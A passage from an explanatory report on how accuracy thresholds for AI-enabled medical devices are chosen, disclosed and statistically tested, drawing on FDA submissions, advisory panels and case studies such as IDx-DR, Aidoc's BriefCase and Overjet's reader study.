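| Value the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Value the paper calls the endpoint | 85% | 82.5% |
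| Patients classified correctly | 173 of 198 | 556 of 621 |
| Main result, from a statistical model | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8–91.2% | 88.3–92.7% |

The trial would succeed if the data showed that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%, allowing a 2.5% chance of error on each measure. The calculation of how many patients to enrol used higher values for both measures. If the software's true sensitivity was 85%, a trial with 149 diseased patients had about an 85% chance of showing that sensitivity was above 75%.

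The specificity result passes on either reading, but for sensitivity the difference matters. The sensitivity estimate of 87.2% is above 85%, but its confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial didn't establish that the software finds at least 85% of cases. With 198 diseased patients, an observed sensitivity of about 81% would have ruled out a true sensitivity of 75%, while ruling out 85% would have required about 90%. FDA usually prefers the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed the threshold, and by that standard the effective threshold was 75%. The paper's statement that the system "exceeded all pre-specified superiority endpoints" makes the test sound harder than it was.

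Accounting for the patients left out of the analysis supports the same conclusion. Of the 892 who completed the study, 33 got no result because the software rejected their images, and ten of those had the disease. Counting all ten as misses would lower sensitivity to 83% (173 of 208). That is somewhat harsh, because the product's instructions say to retest or refer anyone who gets no result. Another 40 patients lacked a complete grading from the reading centre. When Abràmoff and colleagues made worst-case assumptions about them, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%. That still ruled out 75%, but the estimate was now below 85%.

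The researchers designed the study "with input from" FDA on the endpoints, the statistics and the design, and discussed the higher pair of values with the agency beforehand. The paper and FDA's summary both attribute that pair to expected enrolment and to "prespecified regulatory requirements". FDA was therefore involved in setting the values, but neither document shows who first proposed 85% or what clinical argument supported it.

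The paper does explain why sensitivity matters more. A missed patient may lose the chance of early treatment, while a false alarm leads only to a visit to an eye specialist. It also cites three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. The 75% value is just above the highest of these. That may be a coincidence, but requiring better sensitivity than a specialist's examination would be a sensible way to derive a minimum from the literature.

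FDA based its acceptance of the result more on the consequences of a missed case than on any particular percentage. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch what an earlier one missed, and patients should be seeing an eye specialist anyway. The software also did better on the most urgent cases, finding 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed a threat to their sight. A 13% miss rate would be much harder to accept in software that detects brain bleeds.

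An almost identical version of the software had scored 97% on a laboratory data set, ten points above the trial result. The experts had graded the same images as the software in the laboratory, but in the trial they had better photographs of a larger area, taken by professionals, and could see disease that the software had little chance of detecting. A maker that set its threshold from the laboratory score could have failed the trial with the same product.

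FDA's special controls for this device type (21 CFR 886.1100) require makers to measure sensitivity, specificity and predictive values under the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals, and to test how results vary between users and cameras. They set no minimum, so 85% did not become a rule. When the company, by then named Digital Diagnostics, updated the software in 2022, it used the old version (the predicate) as the benchmark in place of the original thresholds. It compared the two versions on data from 850 of the trial's participants. According to Innolitics, sensitivity was 87.69% for the new version and 87.37% for the old one.

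Products that meet the same two minimums can still balance missed cases against referrals of healthy people differently. *Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Autonomous Detection* (2021) reports that EyeArt, a competing product, had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 85.0% for the same level of disease, counting eyes rather than patients. Both estimates exceed IDx-DR's higher pair of minimums, but EyeArt appears to miss fewer cases than IDx-DR and refer more healthy people.

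### What the skin lesion panel said

FDA sometimes asks outside experts what the threshold should be. In July 2022 it convened an advisory panel on skin lesion analysers, devices that use an algorithm to help judge whether a mark on the skin is cancer. FDA presented proposed thresholds for three skin cancers (melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma) and asked what would be acceptable for dermatologists, primary care doctors and members of the public.

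FDA's *24 Hour Summary General and Plastic Surgery Devices Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022) records no agreement on a numerical threshold. The panel preferred a threshold showing that the device improves the clinician's performance or benefits the patient. It wanted higher sensitivity and specificity from a device that works alone than from one that assists a doctor. Members regarded the risk of missing a cancer as very high, but also wanted FDA to weigh the cost and distress of false alarms.

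This advice makes a single acceptance threshold for the AI component hard to defend. Suppose a dermatologist catches 90% of melanomas unaided and a family doctor catches 60%. A device with 80% sensitivity might help the family doctor a great deal. It might barely help the dermatologist, and could even do harm if the dermatologist defers to it. The threshold then applies to the combined performance of doctor and device, so testing it requires doctors to take part in the study.

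On the second day, the panel considered moving two approved devices, MelaFind and Nevisense, from Class III to Class II. Several members opposed the move, according to FDA's second *24 Hour Summary*. The chief executive of SciBase, which makes Nevisense, also opposed it. SciBase had a commercial interest in keeping competitors on the harder Class III route. Most members thought FDA lacked the information to write adequate special controls.

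FDA reclassified the devices anyway. In *Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices for Melanoma Detection and Electrical Impedance Spectrometers* (2026), which took effect in April 2026, it replied that the evidence from MelaFind's approval and published studies, among other sources, was sufficient. In response to the panel, it added that makers must test across ages, body sites and skin types, and must collect data after sale unless FDA decides that the earlier evidence makes this unnecessary.

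### When FDA publishes the criteria

In one 510(k) route, the Safety and Performance Based Pathway that FDA set out in 2019 guidance, the agency sets the pass marks for every maker in advance. It publishes test methods and acceptance criteria for a well-understood type of device. A maker still names a predicate, but it can show equivalence by meeting the published criteria instead of running direct comparison tests. FDA is supposed to choose criteria that match the performance of devices already on the market.

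FDA has published criteria for device types including urinary catheters, bone screws, skin electrodes and receiving coils for MRI scanners, but it does not appear to have done so for any type of AI-enabled device. Companies that make MRI coils can measure the signal on a standard test object, so they all effectively take the same test. A similar test for software that finds bleeds on head scans would need a shared set of scans with reliable answers, and somebody would have to keep the set secret so that companies couldn't train on it.

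### Who checks the maker's choice

Most thresholds for AI have no fixed value in law, so a lot depends on whether the reviewer knows enough to challenge a weak proposal. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* reports that the FDA lost many people with this kind of knowledge in early 2025, during the Trump administration's cost-cutting campaign. About 15 of the roughly 40 AI scientists in the Division of Imaging, Diagnostics and Software Reliability were laid off or chose to leave. The division's staff had tested device algorithms in various clinical situations and advised senior regulators on whether the technology was safe. The Digital Health Center of Excellence, which worked on AI policy, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. Two former employees told Reuters that the workload of some reviewers had nearly doubled.

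A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, replied that the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI-enabled devices as to any other product and is still recruiting people with expertise in AI. Reuters' account of the cuts relies on current and former staff, and nothing public shows that FDA has accepted lower thresholds since the cuts. Outsiders would struggle to notice such a change because the discussions in which a reviewer might ask for a higher threshold are confidential.

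In the European Union, the maker also chooses the threshold, and a notified body checks it. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority designates to assess devices. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires the maker to specify in its clinical evaluation plan how it will judge whether the device's benefits outweigh its risks, given the state of the art. The notified body reviews that choice and can refuse a certificate if it finds the evidence too weak. The regulation sets no minimum sensitivity for diagnostic software, so two notified bodies could reasonably accept different values for similar products. The EU's AI Act will require makers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they have defined beforehand, but it doesn't set the values either.

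## What thresholds have been accepted, and how many are public?

Some of the thresholds that makers and FDA agree on privately appear later in the summary that the maker writes and FDA posts after clearance. The usual published threshold for both sensitivity and specificity is 80%, and devices tend to exceed it by about ten percentage points. Many summaries give results without a threshold, and some give neither, so it is unknown how well the published thresholds represent the unpublished ones.

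### The largest tabulation

The biggest available collection of thresholds is in the *Definitive Guide to AI/ML SaMD Acceptance Criteria* (2025), which the consultancy Innolitics published for device makers. ("SaMD" is software as a medical device.) Its author, Yujan Shrestha, started with more than 97,000 public 510(k) and De Novo documents and identified 784 submissions for AI software, 673 of which gave at least one performance figure or threshold. Shrestha then used scripts and a language model to extract 2,217 thresholds and 6,396 observed results.

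| Metric | Median threshold | Median result | Median gap where both are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.896 | 0.113 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.925 | 0.114 |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.957 | 0.030 |
| Dice overlap | 0.69 | 0.860 | 0.130 |
| Distance between outlines (HD95) | 4.77 mm | 2.30 mm | 1.87 mm |
| Time to notify a clinician | 210 s | 47 s | 59 s |

Lower is better for the last two metrics. The final column covers only results that Innolitics could match to a threshold, so it doesn't equal the difference between the medians.

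Summaries that state thresholds for both sensitivity and specificity usually give 80% for each. The median AUC threshold is 0.95, which matches the unwritten target for triage products, but the mean is 0.89, so some products must have had much lower thresholds. Dice thresholds cluster around 0.80 and 0.65, and the median of 0.69 falls between the clusters. Innolitics notes that small structures get lower Dice thresholds. That makes sense because a one-millimetre error at the edge removes a larger share of a small organ than of a large one.

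A ten-point gap doesn't necessarily mean that the thresholds are too easy, because FDA generally wants the lower end of the uncertainty range to exceed the threshold. In a test with 100 diseased patients, software would have to find about 89 of them to show a sensitivity above 80%. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, a study of software that detects weak pumping of the heart, used this rule with a threshold of 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. Innolitics doesn't separate such thresholds from those that apply to the observed result alone. Makers also have a commercial reason to prefer a wide margin, since it lets them run a smaller study.

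The tabulation has several weaknesses. Innolitics guarantees its clients a finished FDA submission in three months, so a quick formula for thresholds suits its business. Shrestha checked a random sample of the extracted values by hand but gives no error rate. He also checked the results against his own intuition, but this could easily miss errors that matched what he expected. Some figures differ between the text and the table. The median observed sensitivity, for example, is given as both 0.88 and 0.896.

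A few products also supply a large share of the values. Most devices contributed about two thresholds, but some programs that outline organs for radiotherapy contributed more than 100 each. Shrestha doesn't think this affects his recommendations. He is probably right about sensitivity and specificity, because outlining software mostly reports other measures. But for Dice, one product that outlines 100 organs counts as much as 50 ordinary products, and a median that gave each product equal weight could be quite different.

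Finally, the data come only from devices that FDA let onto the market. They show that FDA has often accepted 80%, but not whether it would have accepted 75%.

### How far other studies agree

No academic study appears to have tabulated thresholds for AI-enabled devices on a similar scale, but several have collected observed results, which broadly support the Innolitics figures.

FDA researchers read the summaries of 82 triage devices by hand and found an average sensitivity of 95% and an average specificity of 89% (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2024, *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*). Yuba and Iwasaki (2022, *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices*) found an average sensitivity of 93.6% and an average specificity of 92.8% for 16 products that flag brain bleeds or blocked arteries in the brain. Innolitics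 reports higher specificity than sensitivity, unlike the FDA researchers, perhaps because Innolitics mixes triage with other kinds of software.

Yuba and Iwasaki's list also includes ProFound AI, software that looks for breast cancer on three-dimensional mammograms. Its maker tested it with 24 readers, whose sensitivity rose from 77% to 85% and specificity from 62% to 69% when they used the software. The product would have failed an 80% minimum for specificity, even though readers did better with it on both measures. The 80% convention suits tests of software alone much better than tests of doctors using software.

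Thompson (2023), a lawyer who advises device makers, gives a much higher rule of thumb in *Unpacking Averages*. He tells clients to expect 95%, and he tested this on 2,335 results from about 570 summaries. About 58% of the results were 95% or higher, and he rarely saw a sensitivity or specificity below 70%. He counted results, not thresholds, so his figures don't really contradict the 80% median. A device that scored 95% may have needed only 85%. He also included devices without AI and pooled sensitivity and specificity with three other measures. As he points out, makers with good results are probably more willing to publish them.

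Thresholds for riskier devices are not much better documented. *Nonconcurrent Control Use in FDA Approval of High-Risk Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Dhruva and colleagues, 2025) examined treatment devices that went through premarket approval between 2019 and 2023. These devices are mostly implants, and FDA publishes a detailed summary of the evidence for nearly all of them. In 63 analyses the maker compared its device with a performance goal, and the device met the goal in 62. FDA had established none of the goals beforehand. The summaries attribute 52 of them to published literature or earlier trials and give no origin for the other 11. One maker turned to a performance goal after its device had failed a comparison with a control group.

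### Working backwards from a competitor's result

Innolitics advises makers to pick a plausible number first and then look for evidence to justify it. It suggests starting with 0.80 for sensitivity, specificity and Dice, and 0.90 for AUC. If the predicate's summary gives only results, the maker can estimate the threshold by subtracting 0.1 from the sensitivity, specificity or Dice score, or 0.05 from the AUC, and rounding to the nearest 0.05.

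BraveCX, the chest X-ray software whose maker published its targets, provides a small check of this rule. Its predicate, from Lunit, had a sensitivity of 88.9% for pneumothorax, a specificity of 90.5% and an AUC of 0.963. Applying the rule to these figures gives targets of 80%, 80% and 0.90. BraveCX's actual targets were 80%, 80% and 0.95, so the rule is right for sensitivity and specificity but too low for AUC.

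The same rule can produce a threshold lower than the predicate's. If a predicate scored 82% against a threshold of 80%, a competitor who sees only the score would subtract ten points, round to 70%, and start negotiations ten points below the predicate's threshold. FDA has the predicate's file, so it can object.

Researchers outside FDA also borrow thresholds. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, which tested language models and other software on messages from patients, set a benchmark of 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity for triage without a doctor. It cites the IDx-DR trial as the basis, although the endpoints it quotes from that trial are 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity.

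For a maker whose device misses a main threshold, Innolitics lists four options:

- improve the model until it passes;
- change the labelling to exclude the patients on whom it does badly;
- switch to a different measure, such as the overlap of boxes instead of hand-drawn outlines;
- lower the threshold and justify the new one from a comparable device or the literature.

If the device misses only a secondary threshold, the guide says, the maker can submit the failing result and will probably still get clearance.

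Excluding a group of patients can be reasonable, since it at least warns doctors not to use the software on them. Changing a threshold can be reasonable too, because the first one may have been a bad guess. But a maker that lowers the threshold or changes the measure after seeing the result removes most of the protection of a fixed threshold, unless it then tests the device on new cases. The public summary might show only the final threshold and that the device passed.

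Thresholds can also go up, either because FDA asks or because the maker chooses to raise them. Innolitics, a consultancy, gives makers a reason to raise their own after a good test result: "To make it harder for future competitors to use you as a predicate." This is only one consultancy's advice, and there are no figures on how many makers follow it, but it suggests that some published thresholds reflect the maker's test score or market position as much as what patients need.

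### What the summaries leave out

Academic reviews of FDA's public documents have counted how often a summary gives accuracy figures, but not how often it gives a threshold. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Health Forum, 2025) covers 691 devices. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers 903, including most of the same devices. The third row comes from *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, which covers devices from 2024.

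| Devices | Sensitivity given | Specificity given | AUC given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 691, up to July 2023 | 24% | 22% | 6% |
| 903, up to August 2024 | 20% | 19% | 9% |
| 168, from 2024 only | 32% | 29% | – |

Software that outlines a tumour or measures a blood vessel often has no sensitivity to report, and the list also includes whole scanners, so the missing figures don't show that three-quarters of makers hide their results. Innolitics examined only summaries for software and found some performance figure or threshold in 86% of them. But it counted nearly three results for every threshold, which suggests that readers often see a result without the threshold it had to meet. Innolitics doesn't state how many of the 784 submissions disclosed a threshold, so the share of AI-enabled devices with a public threshold remains unknown.

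Details of the studies are often missing too. Windecker and colleagues found that summaries for 505 of the 903 devices (55.9%) reported a clinical performance study, those for 218 (24.1%) stated that there had been none, and those for 180 (19.9%) didn't mention one. Among the 505, about half did not give the study's design, 29% gave data by sex, and 23% gave data by age. In the JAMA Health Forum study, 368 of 691 summaries gave no sample size, and only 31 gave the demographics of the people in the test. Without such details, a sensitivity of 90% is hard to compare with a threshold or with another product's score.

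Reporting has improved on some aspects but not clearly overall. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, searched 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six aspects of trustworthy AI, including fairness, robustness and explainability. The share with evidence on fairness, such as results for separate groups of patients, rose from 13% to 34%, while the share with evidence on usability fell from 36% to 16%. Later summaries were no more likely to cover at least three of the six. These percentages overstate how often makers report such evidence, because they leave out 586 summaries in which the researchers found no relevant evidence. The paper reports that 25% of the remaining 519 summaries had nothing on any of the six aspects, but the share is about 65% when all 1,105 are counted.

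Evidence of benefit to patients is rarer still. Abulibdeh, Lunde and colleagues reviewed 1,357 devices in PLOS Digital Health in August 2026 and found registered trials for only 34. The main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure for 28 of these, workflow for three, and an outcome such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently for only three. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three registered trials.

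The figure of three is probably too low, because the researchers found trials mainly by collecting registration numbers from FDA's pages, which misses any trial that the maker didn't list there. Windecker and colleagues looked at a smaller set of devices and counted 53 with a prospective study, and FDA's triage researchers cite four studies in which such software improved treatment or patients' outcomes. Even if the true figure were several times higher, nearly all devices would still lack such a trial.

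### Why a missing summary does not prove a missing study

Federal rules require only a "brief discussion" of the tests behind a 510(k). As Thompson explains, the rules don't specify a performance metric, so a maker can run a full accuracy study, send it to FDA and publish only the conclusion that the device performs as well as its predicate. A maker can also skip the published summary and promise to provide its submission on request, but few choose this option.

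FDA rarely publishes its own summary of a decision. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found one for only 46 of the 903 devices they examined. Complete submissions are public even less often. The search tool *FDA AI Search* (2026) covers 1,247 devices, and FDA had released the full submission, minus trade secrets, under the Freedom of Information Act for about 1% of them.

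Some studies are published outside the device summaries. The JAMA Health Forum study found peer-reviewed papers for 272 of its 691 devices, while 166 had summaries that gave a sensitivity. IDx-DR's 75% threshold is in a journal article. Other devices, such as software that arranges scans in a work list, may never have needed a clinical study.

In some cases, though, no study exists. In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 22.8% of the AI devices had no reported clinical testing and relied on their similarity to a predicate. Makers have also recalled a larger share of the devices whose summaries don't mention a clinical study than of those whose summaries report one. A hospital choosing between two products can't tell from a summary without figures whether the maker ran a good study and kept it private, ran a poor one or ran none, so it would have to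 ask the maker.

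## How is a device tested against its threshold?

A device can score above the threshold by luck. Software with a true sensitivity of only 70% would find at least nine of ten bleeds about 15% of the time. FDA prefers the lower confidence limit to be above the threshold, which guards against such lucky results.

### The test and its price

Suppose the goal for the bleed-finding software is 80% sensitivity. The study starts by assuming that the software's true sensitivity, across all the patients it is meant for, is 80% or lower. This assumption is called the null hypothesis. The maker runs the software on the test cases and calculates a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity. If the lower end of the interval is above 80%, the data contradict the null hypothesis and the software passes. Chen, Lu and Simonetti, who all work at FDA's device centre, give this comparison as an example of an acceptance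 criterion in *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023).

The test can go wrong by passing weak software or by failing good software. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so software whose true sensitivity is exactly 80% passes no more than about one time in 40. The maker controls the risk of failing good software through the number of cases. A common aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing if the software is as good as the maker expects. By the normal approximation, the number of positive cases this takes is

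n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the goal and p₁ is the true sensitivity that the maker expects. With a goal of 80% and an expected sensitivity of 90%, the top line is (1.96 × 0.4 + 0.842 × 0.3)², or about 1.07, and the bottom line is 0.01. The maker needs 108 scans with a bleed, and the software passes if it finds at least 95 of them (88%). If its true sensitivity is 85%, it is still better than the goal, but it would pass this test only about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance, the maker would need 471 bleeds.

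| Goal | Positive cases needed if true sensitivity is 90% | Positive cases needed if true sensitivity is 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 54 | 133 |
| 80% | 108 | 471 |
| 85% | 363 | No number is enough |

The gap between the goal and the expected result largely determines what the study costs, because the maker has to obtain every scan and pay experts to establish the right answer. For software that actually finds 90% of bleeds, lowering the goal from 85% to 80% cuts the number of positive cases needed by 70%. Because a smaller study gives a less precise estimate, the software must still score near 88% to pass, and 81% would not be enough. Passing then supports only the claim that sensitivity is above 80%.

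Specificity needs its own test on scans without a bleed, and the software normally has to pass both. If each test has 80% power and the two are independent, the chance of passing both is only 64%. Shrestha and Dahal (2026), in *What FDA Reviewers Will Ask About Your Sensitivity/Specificity Sample Size*, plan for a 90% chance of passing both, using exact probabilities instead of the approximation. With goals of 80%, an expected sensitivity of 90% and an expected specificity of 92%, they arrive at 179 positive and 113 negative cases. They also show that enrolling 250 patients can yield only about 34 positive cases, if 15% of the patients have the disease and a tenth of the cases prove unusable. FDA has no general rule on sample size.

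### BriefCase, a test with stated goals

Aidoc's BriefCase includes a triage program that flags chest X-rays with a possible pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. FDA cleared the program in March 2022. Aidoc tested it on 619 stored X-rays from five sites, four of them in the United States. Of the X-rays, 139 showed a pneumothorax and 480 did not.

Aidoc's public summary, which Innolitics reproduces, states the goals only in the passage reporting that the software met them. The goals are an AUC of 0.95 and a sensitivity and specificity of 80% each. The case counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and the pass marks from an exact version of the test.

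| | Goal | Needed to pass | Observed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 121 of 139 | 131 of 139 (94.2%) | 89.9–97.8% |
| Specificity | 80% | 402 of 480 | 436 of 480 (90.8%) | 88.1–93.1% |
| AUC | 0.95 | Lower limit above 0.95 | 0.969 | 0.954–0.985 |

The software passed all three tests under the strict rule because each lower limit was above its goal. It could have missed ten more cases and still met the sensitivity goal. The AUC goal was much harder to meet, with the lower limit only 0.004 above it, so the test was harder than the 80% goals alone suggest.

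Another BriefCase program passed by a narrower margin. It looks for pulmonary embolisms (clots in the lung's arteries) on CT scans ordered for other reasons. According to Innolitics, Aidoc tested an early version on only 78 positive cases and reported a sensitivity of 89.7% with a lower limit of 80.8%. That corresponds to detecting 70 of the 78 cases, and one more miss would have pushed the lower limit below 80%. Even software with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail a test of this size about four times in ten.

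### How many flags are right

Flags are less often correct when a disease is rare, as in the earlier head-scan example. If a program has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and 1% of a hospital's scans show the disease, about 4% of its flags will be correct.

| Per 10,000 scans | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 1,980 | 2,060 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 7,920 | 7,940 |
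| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 2,060 flags, or about 4%, are correct. A program this weak would rarely pass a test with 80% goals, but a program that passes may be only slightly better. With the sensitivity and specificity that Aidoc observed for pneumothorax, about 9% of flags would be correct at the same 1% prevalence.

Makers enrich their test sets with more diseased cases than a hospital would see, which hides the problem by raising the share of flags that are correct. Without enrichment, a maker that needed 108 bleeds and found them in 2% of scans would have to collect about 5,400 scans. In February 2025, FDA cleared a newer version of the embolism software, which Aidoc had tested on 498 scans, nearly half of them with a clot. In that test, sensitivity, specificity and the share of flags that were correct were all about 91%. Aidoc's summary gives the share of correct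 flags as 22.2%, which fits a hospital where 2% to 3% of scans show a clot. Aidoc deserves credit for publishing the lower figure, but the summary sets no goal for it.

Whether 4% or 22% is good enough depends on what happens after the software flags a scan. In triage, a radiologist reads every scan anyway, so a false alarm takes some attention and slightly delays other patients. If the same software sent patients for treatment without a doctor's review, 25 false alarms for each real case would be indefensible.

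### The cut-off

Passing the test can also leave open how to balance missed cases against false alarms. In March 2026, FDA cleared a BriefCase program that looks for four conditions on CT, including pneumothorax. Aidoc reported results for each condition at a default cut-off and four alternatives. The pneumothorax results come from 134 positive and 146 negative scans. The last column applies them to a hospital where 1% of scans show pneumothorax.

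| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed, of 134 | False alarms, of 146 | Correct flags at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 98.5% | 89.0% | 2 | 16 | 8% |
| Fairly sensitive | 97.8% | 93.2% | 3 | 10 | 13% |
| Default | 94.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 6 | 19% |
| Fairly specific | 90.3% | 97.3% | 13 | 4 | 25% |
| Most specific | 88.8% | 98.6% | 15 | 2 | 40% |

All five rows meet the 80% goals, even at the lower limits. But the most specific setting misses 15 cases, compared with two for the most sensitive. A busy trauma centre and a clinic with few emergencies might reasonably choose different settings.

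The maker should fix each cut-off before the test. Shrestha and Dahal point out that choosing a cut-off after seeing the results makes the confidence interval too optimistic, because the maker has picked the setting that happened to suit those cases. Aidoc chose its alternative cut-offs so that the lower limits of the confidence intervals stayed at 80% or above. That would be a weakness if Aidoc used the test scans to choose them, but it is unclear from the summary whether it did.

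Repeated testing has a similar effect. A maker that runs ten versions of a model on the same 500 scans and submits the best one has partly fitted the model to those scans, even if it never trained on them. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for detection software, discourages reusing test scans. If a maker does so anyway, FDA recommends drawing the scans at random from a growing collection, limiting how often each one is used, logging every access and keeping the scans away from the engineers. The maker should also report results separately for new and reused scans, since a better score on the reused scans would suggest that the model had been tuned to them.

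### Which cases, and who says what they show

Any performance goal is easier to meet with an easy test set, and healthy patients are the easiest negative cases. In Aidoc's pneumothorax study, 61% of the X-rays selected as negative showed no disease at all, and 26% showed some other lung problem. In an intensive care unit, where few X-rays are normal, the software might raise false alarms more often than its 90.8% specificity implies.

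FDA accepts test sets enriched with diseased cases and with difficult ones, and it calls adding difficult cases stress testing. Difficult cases can make the software look worse than it would in practice. They can also exaggerate its benefit to doctors if it helps most with those cases. FDA advises makers not to select cases by how well the software handles them, because that would defeat the purpose of the test.

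The reference standard adds another uncertainty, which the confidence interval often doesn't include. For the pneumothorax study, two radiologists judged each X-ray and a third settled disagreements. Aidoc's summary lists 444 cases as negative at selection but 480 as negative in the results, so the radiologists apparently changed at least 36 cases from positive to negative. If they were wrong about all 36, the software's sensitivity would have been 75% (131 of 175) if it had missed every one, which is below the goal, and 95% if it had flagged them all. Both assumptions are extreme, and the radiologists' review is probably more reliable than the original labels, but the range from 75% to 95% is far wider than the published interval of 89.9–97.8%.

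FDA recommends that makers account for such disagreement in the interval where appropriate. Where medicine allows it, a better solution is a reference standard that doesn't rely on reading the same image. For MammoScreen 4, which looks for breast cancer on mammograms, the French company Therapixel used biopsies to confirm cancer and later imaging to confirm its absence, according to Innolitics. One drawback is that the test excludes patients who never return for later imaging, and they may differ from those who do.

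### Groups and hospitals that the test barely covers

Software can pass overall and still work badly for one group of patients. If it finds 90% of bleeds in most patients but only 60% in a group that makes up a tenth of the cases, overall sensitivity falls only to 87%, and with enough cases the software still passes.

FDA doesn't expect a study large enough to prove that each important group meets the goal, unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that group. Estimates for single groups can therefore be very uncertain. In the pneumothorax study, 33 of the 619 X-rays came from GE machines. If pneumothorax was as common in those X-rays as in the whole set, about seven of them showed it. Even if the software found all seven, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would extend down to 59%. Aidoc had no data on the patients' ethnicity, so nobody could check whether performance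 differed by ethnicity.

Chen and colleagues warn against test data that resemble the training data "too well", which happens when a maker randomly splits one hospital's scans into a training set and a test set. The software may then have learned patterns specific to that hospital's scanners and staff, and so score higher on the test than it would at a new hospital. They recommend test data from several health systems in different places.

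Makers meet this recommendation to different degrees. Therapixel kept some sources of mammograms out of training and tested only on those. Aidoc tested its newer embolism software on scans that differed from the training scans "in time or center", so some may have come from the same hospitals at a later date. Testing on later scans from the same hospitals guards against software that has memorised particular patients, but it is weaker evidence of how the software will perform at a new hospital.

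### When clinicians are part of the test

All of these tests score the software alone. If the software is meant to help clinicians find something, a reader study is a more direct test of whether it does. Several clinicians read the same images with and without the software, and the maker compares their accuracy.

Overjet ran such a study for software that marks periapical radiolucencies, dark areas around the tip of a tooth's root that can indicate infection. FDA cleared the software in September 2023, and Innolitics reproduces the clearance summary. Nineteen dentists read 379 dental X-rays. According to three root-canal specialists, 190 of the X-rays showed at least one dark area. In the first session, each dentist read half of the images with the software's marks and half without. After a four-week break to let memories fade, they read all the images again with the halves swapped.

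| | Change with the software | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (main endpoint) | +0.048 | +0.030 to +0.066 |
| Sensitivity | +13.6 points | +11.0 to +16.5 |
| Specificity | −7.1 points (83.2% to 76.1%) | −9.9 to −4.2 |

With the software, the average dentist found about 26 more of the 190 diseased images and raised false alarms on about 13 more of the 189 clean ones. Overjet wrote in its summary that specificity "decreased slightly". The confidence interval for the change is entirely below zero, so the decrease is very unlikely to be due to chance.

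Because Overjet made AUC the main endpoint, the study could succeed regardless of specificity at the threshold dentists used. A good argument for that choice is that software that merely made dentists more inclined to say "yes" would raise sensitivity and lower specificity but leave AUC about the same. The rise in AUC is therefore evidence that the dentists got better at telling diseased teeth from healthy ones. In principle, they could have used a stricter standard for calling a tooth diseased, kept specificity at 83% and still found more disease.

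But the dentists didn't, and patients get the decisions that dentists actually make. In the study, where half of the images showed disease, the software added two correct findings for each extra false alarm. If only 10% of images showed disease, the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would add nearly five false alarms for each extra correct finding. AUC doesn't depend on how common the disease is or on how much harm each kind of error does. Using it as the endpoint therefore didn't settle whether the extra findings justified the extra false alarms, a clinical judgement that weighs untreated infections against unnecessary follow-up or treatment.

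Overjet's choice followed FDA's advice to use AUC or a similar measure in the main analysis and to report sensitivity and specificity as secondary results. The special controls for detection software list several "appropriate diagnostic accuracy measures", so the maker can choose among them. If Overjet had also needed to show that specificity fell by no more than five points, the study would have failed.

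Software can raise clinicians' sensitivity without lowering their specificity. In a reader study of MammoScreen 3, radiologists' sensitivity rose from 70.6% to 79.3% and their specificity from 81.5% to 83.6%, according to Innolitics. Some makers choose an endpoint that also scores where readers place their marks. Innolitics summarises one such study, in which readers' scores on that endpoint improved and false marks fell from 0.42 to 0.33 per image.

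The result also depends on what is counted. When Overjet tested its software without dentists, sensitivity was 88% per image but 66% per dark area, because an image with three dark areas can count as a success when the software finds only one. The software would have met an 80% goal per image but missed it per dark area. Software that assists a doctor can also get clearance with a low score when tested alone. *From X-Rays to AI* lists a stroke assessment program with a sensitivity of 68%, and its maker also tested the program in a reader study.

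A reader study is still artificial, because the clinicians know that no patient depends on their answers, and they may notice that half of the images are abnormal and start to expect disease. FDA therefore describes a trial in ordinary practice as the direct test and a reader study on stored images as a possible substitute. For a rare disease, a trial may need too many patients to be practical.

### How much worse is still acceptable

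When a maker compares its device with an older one or with doctors, it can aim to show that the device is better (superiority) or that it isn't much worse (non-inferiority). Non-inferiority needs a margin, the largest drop in performance that the maker and FDA will accept. The maker calculates a confidence interval for the difference in performance (the new device's result minus that of the older device or the doctors). The device passes if the lower end of the interval is above the negative of the margin.

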